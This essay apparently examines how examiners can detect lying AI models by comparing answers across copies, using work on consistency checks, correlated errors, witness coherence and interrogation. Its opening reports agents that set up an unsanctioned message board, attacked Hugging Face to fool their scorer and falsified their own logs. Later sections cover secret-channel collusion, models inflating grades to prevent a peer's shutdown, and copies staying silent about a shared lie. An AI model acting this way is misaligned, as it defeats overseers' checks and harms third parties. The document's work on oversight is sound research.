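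In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published these figures in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

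This was an attack, not a test of lying, and nobody was questioning the agents or comparing their accounts. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The incident matters here because it shows that an assumption of isolation can fail when nobody checks it continuously.

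It also shows how quickly agents can start acting together once they can communicate. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of its first message. Three days later, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, another confirmed it on the board, and hundreds switched to the attack that day. An examiner could have treated the agents' actions as independent, given their weights and tasks, only until the board let one agent's discovery change what all the others did. A failure of isolation is therefore another possible common shock. If such a failure lets the copies agree on a story that passes the examiner's checks, the chance that all their lies go undetected is at least the probability of the failure.

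Copies of the same model mostly did the same thing when they were in the same situation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join, but that total covers the whole period and includes agents that were not active when the attack took place. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so much of the difference between copies came from what each had seen and when. In at least one exception, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an agent judged the activity to be malicious and refused to take part.

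The agents agreed on some things before they communicated. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier, so separate agents had independently thought of leaving messages in the same internal system. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. The researchers suggested that the agents already shared much of the context, because they were instances of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

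The incident included some deception, aimed at the scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and investigators found falsified entries, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not.

The investigation was itself open to correlated deception. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they had to leave much of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but said they could not rule it out.

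Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested in two four-player games whether models would use a secret channel if offered one. They offered one player a private channel to a partner of its choice and told it that the channel was secret and unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted every time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the offer used neutral wording, Qwen accepted in 58% of cases and Claude in all of them. The models were competing for points in a game, so the results don't show that the same models would conspire to lie to an examiner.

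The channel opened only if the partner also agreed, which sometimes prevented the collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a channel, but only 30% of its proposed alliances formed, because it often chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. A group made up only of GPT-4.1 copies would not have faced this obstacle unless GPT-4.1 also tended to refuse invitations.

### The dispute over inevitable collusion

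Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that developers can build groups of AI systems that do not collude, even if each system is far more capable than a human and none can be trusted alone. He wrote that many safety researchers had dismissed using AI systems to check one another because they assumed the systems would act as one. Drexler thought this assumption had discouraged work on promising methods.

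Drexler's argument rests on the conditions that help or hinder collusion. Collusion is easy among a few similar actors who can talk freely, observe one another's actions and deal with one another repeatedly. It becomes harder when there are many actors with different training, knowledge and roles, when information passes only through limited channels, and when each makes a single decision with no later chance to reward or punish the others. It is also harder if one defector can ruin the plan, or if the actors don't know what situation the others are in. Drexler pointed out that developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that hinder collusion, for example by using several different systems to propose answers and others to criticise them.

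The Hugging Face agents had nearly all the advantages on the first list. Most were copies of one model, they could talk freely for days, and they could see one another's results. Their large number was not an obstacle, because an agent that did not take part did not stop the rest.

Someone replying to Drexler made a similar point about human conspiracies. Authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough supporters for a coup. More potential members help a coup because it can succeed without everyone's support, but a single suspect who tells the truth can expose a false alibi. Similarly, when an examiner compares the answers of many copies, one copy that departs from a shared lie is enough to create a discrepancy.

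Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that if twenty entities much smarter than their overseers can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to imagine that the overseers can make them defect. He added that each system could simply estimate how likely the others are to cooperate, perhaps by simulating them, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough.

Drexler did not accept this as an argument against his proposal. He was claiming only that some groups of systems would not collude, and describing one group that would doesn't disprove that. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had asked those who expect collusion to state their assumptions. Yudkowsky agreed that some possible group of twenty superintelligent systems would include a defector, but doubted that current training methods could produce such a group before it was too late. He found it more plausible that weaker systems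 could fail to cooperate, but questioned whether they would be capable enough to help. He also thought it safer to build a system that doesn't think about minds at all than a set of systems that watch one another for deception, since those systems would have to think about deception constantly.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the systems would gain anything by acting together. Yudkowsky assumes there is an outcome they all prefer. Drexler aims to remove any such outcome by giving them different and opposing roles. A critic whose only goal is to find errors gains nothing by keeping quiet about one, but developers can't be sure that training has given it that goal. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication in five models of work by Potter and colleagues, found that models sometimes inflated another AI system's grade or took other steps to prevent its shutdown, especially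 if the two had worked well together. The models protected a human colleague facing dismissal about as much, so this does not look like special loyalty to other AI systems.

Copies are the hardest case for Drexler's argument. One commenter objected that copies may have no reason to defect against one another, depending on how they make decisions. Suppose an examiner questions two copies that have told the same lie, and offers each a reward for exposing it. If both stay silent, each scores 3. If both expose the lie, each scores 1. If only one exposes it, that copy scores 5 and the other scores 0. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will expose the lie, because that scores more whatever the other does. But suppose the copy believes that, whichever choice it makes, the other will make the same one with probability *s*. Its expected score is then 3*s* if it stays silent and *s* + 5(1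 − *s*) if it exposes the lie, so silence is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about which of these calculations is rational. The commenter did not know of any method for building systems that reason in the first way and treat a copy as if it were a stranger, but would have been reassured if developers had one. A larger reward for defecting alone would help the examiner in this example. If a lone defector scored 50 instead of 5, silence would be better only when *s* was above about 96%. An exact copy with the same input might reasonably be that confident, but a different model would have much less reason to be.

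Having many systems also makes a shared lie less likely to be exposed when they are copies of one model than when they decide independently. Suppose each of twenty systems has a 10% chance of exposing the lie. The chance that none exposes it is 12% if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies that always decide alike.

Drexler conceded that copies always collude in the trivial sense of giving identical, possibly deceptive answers to identical inputs, and that they might also give mutually supporting answers to different inputs. For some purposes, he said, designers must count many copies as a single source of information. Questioning several copies can still be useful because they can contradict one another, but agreement among a hundred copies is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent witnesses.

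Drexler argued that some restrictions work even on copies. An examiner can save the state of a session and restart it many times with different questions, and each restarted copy will not know what the earlier attempts revealed. Copies that cannot communicate also cannot coordinate on anything that only one of them has learned. If one copy of the purchasing agent learns during questioning that the manager has the courier's records, and changes its story to fit them, the others will keep telling the old story.

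## What consistency checks can show

An examiner can collect many answers by opening many copies of a model or restarting one session many times, but may have no way to look up the truth. A consistency check compares the answers for contradictions. The examiner chooses the questions beforehand, whereas in cross-examination each question depends on the earlier answers. Researchers have mostly used these checks to find honest mistakes, so an examiner looking for lies has to work out how much of the evidence still applies.

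### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask the same question repeatedly. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this to find hallucinations. It took a model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 20 more answers to the same question at temperature 1. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports each sentence of the original answer. A sample counts as 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear. The sentence's score is the average. If 15 samples don't support a sentence and 5 do, it scores 0.75, and the model probably made it up.

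The method relies on a model's samples tending to agree about things its training text mentioned often. A model completing "Lionel Messi is a" gives "footballer" a high probability because its training text mentioned Messi many times, so the samples agree. If the name is John Smith, the model spreads its probability over many professions, and the samples differ. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences were at least partly false. The method identified the false sentences better than methods that used the model's own token probabilities. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, used it to measure how well the wording of the sampled answers predicts the wording of the original.

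Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error that it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared each temperature-0 answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

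Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. When errors varied between samples, the detector ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors the figure was 36% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. If all the samples agree, the detector has no spread to measure. It can do worse than chance because right answers sometimes vary a little, while these errors hardly vary.

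This detector would not distinguish a lie that every copy tells from a self-consistent error. Resampling is therefore useful mainly for catching lies that a model makes up anew in each session.

### Rephrased and related questions

An examiner can also reword a question without changing its meaning. The purchasing agent's manager could ask one copy when it ordered the pump and another what date the pump order went out. This tests more than resampling does, because a new prompt can shift the probabilities of all the answers.

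Some of the clearest measurements of this kind come from chess, where two versions of a question can be known to be equivalent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the program should give both versions the same evaluation. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two evaluations are very different, even a beginner can see that at least one must be badly wrong, although no human could say what the right one is.

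Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they used an algorithm that evolves positions towards greater inconsistency instead of choosing positions at random. An examiner who tries a few random rephrasings could similarly miss most of the inconsistencies.

To check a model's answers to related questions against each other, an examiner needs a rule for how the true answers must be related. For example, Fluri and colleagues point out that if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, to be consistent it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. They found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records for successive years broke the rule that a record can't get worse over time. When they asked GPT-3.5 to make bail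 decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

The researchers mostly used rules that have no exceptions, so that every violation was a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors this way. With looser rules, an examiner might mistake a difference in meaning for a contradiction.

Fluri and colleagues suggested that such checks could also detect lies, assuming that a model can stay consistent more easily when it tells the truth. That assumption is plausible for a lie that conflicts with many other facts, such as a false date for an order. It is much less plausible for a lie that follows a fixed rule, such as reporting every amount at 80% of its true value, or for one that gives a true but irrelevant reason.

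### Ten copies that agree

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether it is a lie or an error. Agreement between answers is evidence that they are true only if false answers would probably have differed.

Suppose an examiner asks ten copies of a model why a project was late, and all ten blame a slow supplier. Before asking, the examiner thought there was a 10% chance that the model was deceptive. Assume that the supplier story is true if the model is honest and false if it is deceptive. Assume also that each copy of an honest model would give this answer 90% of the time, and otherwise mention something else. If each copy of a deceptive model gives it with probability *s*, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of deception after ten matching answers at

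0.1 × *s*^10 / (0.1 × *s*^10 + 0.9 × 0.9^10).

The result depends almost entirely on *s*. The table uses the four shares from the experiment in which models invented excuses for late homework, plus 90% for comparison.

| Share of liars' answers that match | Ten liars all give it | Probability of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| 66% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
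| 90% | 35% | 10% |
| 91% | 39% | 11% |

Ten honest copies would all give the answer about 35% of the time. If each lying copy gives it 39% of the time, ten liars would almost never all match, so unanimous agreement nearly rules out deception. If each gives it 90% of the time, liars match as often as honest copies do, and the examiner learns nothing from agreement. At 91%, liars match slightly more often than honest copies, so unanimous agreement makes deception slightly more likely.

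One dissenting copy is only mild evidence of honesty when liars coordinate well. If nine copies blame the supplier and one gives another reason, the probability of deception is 0.04% at a share of 39% and 9.9% at a share of 91%.

The examiner may not know how often a deceptive model would choose the supplier story. Suppose half of all deceptive models would choose it 39% of the time and the other half 91%, for an average of 65%. Using that average in the formula gives a 0.4% chance of deception after ten matching answers. The correct calculation averages the two groups' chances of giving ten matching answers, and the result is 5.8%. Using the average share is the same mistake as putting an average detection chance into the product bound, and it also makes the examiner too confident.

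The examiner can reduce the share of lying copies that give the same answer by asking for more detail. Suppose each lying copy would blame the supplier 91% of the time, but the examiner has also planned to ask whether the supplier missed the delivery or sent the wrong part. If liars choose evenly between these, each gives a particular combination only 45.5% of the time. If honest copies give the true combination 90% of the time, ten matching answers reduce the probability of deception to about 0.01%, instead of raising it to 11%. The question helps only if lying copies have no shared reason to prefer one of the details and honest copies know the answer.

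### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied agreement among unreliable witnesses as a model for coherentism, the theory that beliefs can be justified by the way they fit together. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, traces the modern debate to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis. Lewis imagined several relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report might do little to confirm the story, but their agreement makes it highly probable, because a false witness's story would be "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices". He compared agreement among false witnesses to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large collection.

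Lewis's argument works for liars who each give the supplier story 39% of the time, and would work better if they had thousands of equally good stories. It fails for liars who each give that story 91% of the time, because they are not choosing among equally possible stories at all.

Laurence BonJour, a later coherentist, claimed that agreement could establish a story even if no single report had any credibility, provided that the witnesses were independent. Lewis had denied this, and Olsson showed in 2002 that Lewis was right if one states the conditions in the usual way. Let *A* be the claim that the witnesses make, and let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the events that the first and second witness report it. The reports are conditionally independent if

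P(*W*₂ | *W*₁ and *A*) = P(*W*₂ | *A*), and

P(*W*₂ | *W*₁ and not *A*) = P(*W*₂ | not *A*).

Once the examiner knows whether the claim is true, hearing one witness does not change what they expect from the other. A report has no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so that P(*A* | *W*₁) = P(*A*), and likewise for *W*₂. Under these conditions, P(*A* | *W*₁ and *W*₂) = P(*A*), so the witnesses' agreement gives no evidence for the claim.

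The proof is short when written in odds. If the reports are conditionally independent, each one multiplies the odds of the claim by the chance of that report if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. A report that changes nothing has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. If each report raises the probability of the claim even slightly, so that P(*A* | *W*₁) > P(*A*) and P(*A* | *W*₂) > P(*A*), each ratio is above 1, and the two reports together raise the probability more than either does alone. Olsson adds that Lewis himself used a weaker notion of independence, under which reports that are useless individually can sometimes support the claim together.

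Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, allow witnesses to report different facts. Their independence condition is that the report on fact *i* is independent of all other facts and the reports on them, given whether fact *i* is true. Their reliability condition is *p* > *q* > 0, where *p* is now the chance that a source reports a fact if it is true, and *q* is the chance if it is false. All sources have the same *p* and *q*. A source with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 always tells the truth. They call a source with *p* = *q* a randomizer, and its reports carry no information.

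If *n* sources all report the same claim, and its probability beforehand was *a*, its probability afterwards is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*^*n*), where *x* = *q*/*p*.

The calculation for ten copies uses this formula with *a* = 0.9, *p* = 0.9 and *q* equal to the liars' share. When that share is 39%, *x* is 0.43, and its tenth power is about 0.0002. When the share is 91%, *x* is slightly above 1, which violates the reliability condition. Bovens and Hartmann note that confidence falls when sources are worse than randomizers.

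Copies of a model can also violate the independence condition, because one copy's answer is evidence about the weights they all share. If the supplier story is false, and half of deceptive models tell it in 39% of their copies and the other half in 91%, hearing the story from one copy raises the chance of hearing it from the next from 65% to 75%.

Answers to related questions may fit together without being identical, and a better fit can make them more credible. Bovens and Hartmann consider a search for a body in a city divided into 100 equally likely squares. One witness says that the body is in squares 41 to 60, and another says squares 51 to 70. Both are right only if it is in one of the ten squares where their reports overlap, 51 to 60. If each witness is twice as likely to give a report when it is true as when it is false, the chance that both are right is 27% by their formula. If the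 witnesses had instead named squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, the overlap would still be ten squares, but the chance would rise to 30% because the reports fit together better.

This pattern doesn't hold for every pair of reports. If the witnesses name squares 26 to 60 and 41 to 75, their reports overlap more but are also vaguer. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that nobody can say whether this pair is more coherent than the original, because the answer depends on how reliable the witnesses are. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, they argued that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Olsson (2005) gave a different proof in *The Impossibility of Coherence*.

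These results hold even for witnesses who are independent and individually credible. But they assume, among other things, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations, as a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains. Some philosophers have also questioned what the proofs hold fixed when they compare two sets of reports. The results mean that an examiner who has only a well-fitting set of answers, and no idea how often liars would produce one, can't turn the fit into a probability. They don't undermine the calculation for ten identical answers, in which the examiner knows *p* and *q*.

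### One confession in three hundred

If a model lies in 99% of sessions, an examiner who questions enough copies will eventually get a truthful answer, which will expose the other copies' lies. If it lies in every session, questioning more copies never helps. This suggests that lying 99% of the time differs in kind from always lying, and that it makes sense to treat "schemers", models that deceive persistently in pursuit of hidden goals, as a separate class from models that merely lie a lot.

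A confession may not show that a model is deceptive, because honest models may falsely confess, as human suspects sometimes do when interrogators keep asking loaded questions. Suppose an examiner asks 300 copies whether they have hidden anything. If a deceptive model admits the truth in 1% of sessions, the chance of at least one confession is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance is the same if an honest model falsely confesses in 1% of sessions. The number of confessions also follows the same distribution in both cases, with an average of three, so asking thousands more copies wouldn't help tell the two models apart.

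Even without false confessions, the chance of catching a deceptive model changes gradually as the share of sessions in which it lies rises from 99% to 100%. A model that tells the truth in 0.23% of sessions has an even chance of getting through 300 sessions without a confession. To have the same chance over 3,000 sessions, it would have to tell the truth in only 0.023%. How reliably a model must lie to avoid detection therefore depends on how many copies the examiner can question.

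The objection is strongest when the two rates are equal, but they may differ. If honest models falsely confess in only 0.1% of sessions, 300 copies of an honest model produce at least one confession 26% of the time, compared with 95% for the deceptive model. Seeing at least one confession therefore multiplies the odds of deception by about 3.7. Counting the confessions is much more informative. Three or more would occur 58% of the time with the deceptive model but only 0.36% of the time with an honest one, so seeing that many multiplies the odds by about 160. To use these figures, an examiner has to measure how often models known to be honest falsely confess when asked the same questions.

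The content of a confession can help even when the rates are equal. Suppose three copies of the purchasing agent confess. If they are telling the truth, all three will describe the order that the agent forgot on Monday, and their accounts will match the records. If the confessions are false, one might describe an overpayment, another a lost invoice and the third a favour to a supplier. False confessions could still match each other if the prompt suggested a particular offence. An examiner who asks whether the agent forgot the pump order has supplied the content of the confession, and can learn much less when the copies repeat it.

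### Whether another model is a second witness

Since copies of a model share their weights, an examiner might give the same question and records to a different company's model. The usefulness of this check depends on how often that model would repeat the first model's false answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

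| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

All pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of those on Helm, agreed more than random choice would predict. Models from the same company agreed more than others, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models will tend to choose the same right answer when the key is wrong. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

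Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which doesn't give a rate of agreement on wrong answers. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities match, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement is the same figure for two independent models that are just as accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly. The measure is the gap between observed and expected agreement, divided by the largest gap possible. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would match about 65% of the time. If they actually match 80% of the time, the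 measure is 0.42. Goel and colleagues found that the measure rises as models become more capable.

Shared errors also distort one model's judgments of another, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it judges will mark the false answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they tested overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions, but the small model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of them. The same judge marked a large Llama model right on 67%, compared with its multiple-choice score of 51%. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

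Wrong answers also cluster on questions that every model gets wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

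The Colombian study also shows that comparing models can reveal errors that a majority vote misses. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model gave the right answer, and an examiner looking for disagreement would have found it. The examiner still wouldn't know which answer was right, and would also find disagreement on many questions that the majority got right.

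Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some employers drew the same model, so not all of the difference comes from shared errors.

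An examiner needs to know the chance that a second model will repeat a false answer from the first. Kim and colleagues' rates don't give this directly, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 30% of the first model's false answers, not 60%. If it also confirms 90% of true answers, its agreement triples the odds that an answer is true.

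Tan and colleagues come closer to measuring the right quantity. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. The questions were open-ended, so the models had more ways to be wrong than on a multiple-choice test. The figure leaves out cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time, so a single answer from Llama would probably match more often.

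They used this difference to build a better detector. They fed one model's answer to a second model, trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity, and combined its output with that of a classifier trained on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the chance that the detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one rose from 79% to 87%. Adding a verifier from a different model family can therefore catch some errors that repeated questioning misses.

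These figures all concern mistakes. A second model might repeat a lie less often than an error, because it doesn't share the first model's reason for lying. If the lie is about what happened in one session, the second model can only check it against the records. But a deceptive model that knows which falsehoods other models tend to believe could choose its lies from among them. The second model would then confirm those lies because it believed them, and would do so more often than it repeats ordinary errors on average.

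## Cross-examination

A fixed set of questions tests only the parts of a cover story that the examiner anticipated. In cross-examination, the examiner can ask about details of a false account that first came up during the questioning. Suppose one copy of the purchasing agent blames the late pump on a flood at the supplier's warehouse. A prepared list of questions about orders and deliveries would not cover the flood, but an examiner who can adapt opens a second session with the same records and asks what condition the warehouse was in that week.

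Adapting also reduces the number of questions needed. If each question has four possible follow-ups, depending on the answer, an adaptive examiner asks five questions to go five deep, while a fixed list that covers every path needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341.

The second copy has no information about the first one mentioning a flood, because its input doesn't include that answer. Human suspects are harder to keep ignorant, since they can confer before the interview and they remember what the examiner has already asked.

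Persistent questioning also gives honest copies more chances to contradict one another. To measure how often this happens, the examiner has to set the rule for choosing follow-ups in advance and run the whole procedure on models known to be honest. Measuring each question's error rate separately would not be enough, because the follow-ups are aimed at answers that look weak.

### Questions that liars do not expect

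People are bad at recognising lies. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites an analysis of 206 studies in which people judging whether others were lying were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, has tried to improve on this by changing the questions. Liars prepare for the questions they expect. If the interviewer asks something else, they have to invent an answer on the spot, while truthful people can still rely on memory.

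Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested the idea on pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying. An interviewer questioned the members of each pair separately, first with general questions about what they had done there, then with questions about space and time, such as where they sat relative to the front door and how long the food took to arrive. Members of lying pairs agreed with each other less than members of honest pairs did, but only on the questions about space and time.

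According to the review *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, agreement on the unexpected questions correctly classified between 60% and 80% of truth-tellers and liars. If the accuracy is 60% for both groups, a verdict of lying multiplies the odds that a pair is lying by 1.5. At 80%, it multiplies them by 4. Later studies of adults and children mostly found the same pattern, although in one, honest groups were more consistent on expected questions too. The result fits the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, since liars have no prepared answer to repeat when a question is unexpected.

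The question also has to be one that honest people can answer. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes a study in which interviewers questioned suspects more than once, using focused questions, pressing for quick answers and giving no warning that another interview would follow. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent and more evasive than truth-tellers. But questions about minor details exposed inconsistent liars no better than questions about the main events, and innocent suspects were also somewhat less consistent about minor details, so an obscure question can make an honest witness look deceptive.

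Larger claims for the method have weaker support. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, which pools studies of three techniques including unexpected questions, gives an overall accuracy of 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Parkhouse and Ormerod report an objection by Levine and colleagues that this figure combines statistical classification of the transcripts, which was 78% accurate, with human judgement, which was only 62% accurate.

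Parkhouse and Ormerod then ran their own test with live interviewers. Sixty students fetched boxes from a remote campus building, and another sixty pretended to have done so. The interviewers asked each student ten scripted questions. The first five were general, and the last five were either also general, about how the student had planned the task, or about space and time.

| Last five questions | Truth-tellers believed | Liars caught | Correct overall |
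|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Even the 65%, based on only 20 truth-tellers and 20 liars, was not significantly better than chance. The results also went against the theory that unexpected questions are especially hard for liars. Liars rated the interviews harder than truth-tellers did (4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.3), but the gap was about the same for all three kinds of question.

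This test is only partly relevant to questioning copies of a model. The interviewers spoke to one person at a time, so they had no second account to compare, and they had to judge immediately afterwards. People who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions were unexpected. An examiner of AI models has complete transcripts and as many separate accounts as the budget allows, so the more favourable results from the restaurant study are probably the better guide.

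The two cases differ in what makes a question unexpected. A model in a fresh session has not rehearsed anything, so a question is hard for lying copies if the answer is not in their input and no rule in the weights supplies it. But honest copies must be able to find the answer, or they may invent one too. The purchasing agent's examiner could ask who at the supplier reported the flood and how. If there was a real report, it should be in the agent's log, and honest copies will agree about it. A lying copy has to make up a name or say that the log doesn't show one. All the copies can give the second reply and stay consistent, but it is suspicious if such reports normally appear in the log.

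### Two provers who cannot talk

Human liars are often badly prepared, but computer scientists have asked what questioning can achieve against liars who have prepared as well as possible. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced two-prover interactive proofs, in which two parties with unlimited computing power try to convince an examiner with limited power that a claim is true. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. Ben-Or and his co-authors compared them to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and then face questions in separate rooms.

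Suppose four points are each connected to the other three. Two provers claim that the points can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two connected points share a colour. The claim is false, because four mutually connected points need four colours.

To test the claim, the examiner numbers the points from 1 to 4 and draws two numbers at random, allowing repeats, which gives 16 equally likely ordered pairs. The examiner asks the first prover for the colour of the first point drawn and the second prover for the colour of the second. Their answers must match if the two points are the same and differ otherwise.

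A single prover who heard both questions could always pass by naming the same colour for the same point and different colours for different points. But each prover hears only one question, so its answer can depend only on that question, and its plan is a list of four colours, one for each point. If the two provers' lists differ at some point, they fail when both are asked about that point. If the lists are the same, two points must share a colour, since there are four points and only three colours, and the provers fail when asked about those two. They therefore fail on at least one of the 16 pairs of questions, and escape with probability at most 15/16, or about 94%. Choosing the lists at random doesn't help, because any lists they choose fail on at least one pair.

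The examiner can then repeat the test, drawing fresh numbers for each round after the previous one has ended. The earlier rounds tell the provers nothing about the next draw, so the chance of escaping the next round is again at most 15/16, whatever has happened so far. Every factor in the chain rule obeys this limit, and the chance of escaping *n* rounds is at most

(15/16)^*n*,

which is about 0.16% after 100 rounds. If the examiner asks all the rounds at once, the chances need not multiply, because each prover can then fit its answers to the whole batch of questions it has received.

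This bound holds even if the provers are two copies of one model, with the same weights, the same disposition to lie and the same plan. The independence comes from the examiner's random draws, so the provers' answers can be correlated to any degree.

The bound is slightly loose, because at least two of the 16 pairs always expose the provers. If their lists are identical, two points share a colour, and the examiner can ask one prover about each, in either order. If the lists differ at two or more points, asking both provers about any one of those points exposes them. If the lists differ at only one point, asking both provers about it exposes them, and so does at least one other pair. Either two of the remaining three points share a colour, or those three use all the colours and one of them matches the first prover's colour for the point where the lists differ. The true limit is therefore 7/8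 per round, or about 0.00016% after 100 rounds.

Honest provers must also be able to pass. If points 1 and 2 were not connected, they could share a colour and the claim would be true. But there are six ways to assign the colours, and two honest copies that each picked one at random would match only a sixth of the time. The copies would need a shared rule for choosing, such as taking the first valid colouring in alphabetical order. This problem doesn't arise when the facts allow only one answer, as with questions about what a log contains.

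With one prover, an examiner can check in a reasonable time any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1991 that with two isolated provers, the examiner can check any claim that has a proof a computer could verify in exponential time, even if the proof is far too long to read. For a question 100 symbols long, such a proof could run to 2^100 symbols, or about 10^30. The provers in effect commit themselves to the whole proof, and the examiner tests it at a few random places.

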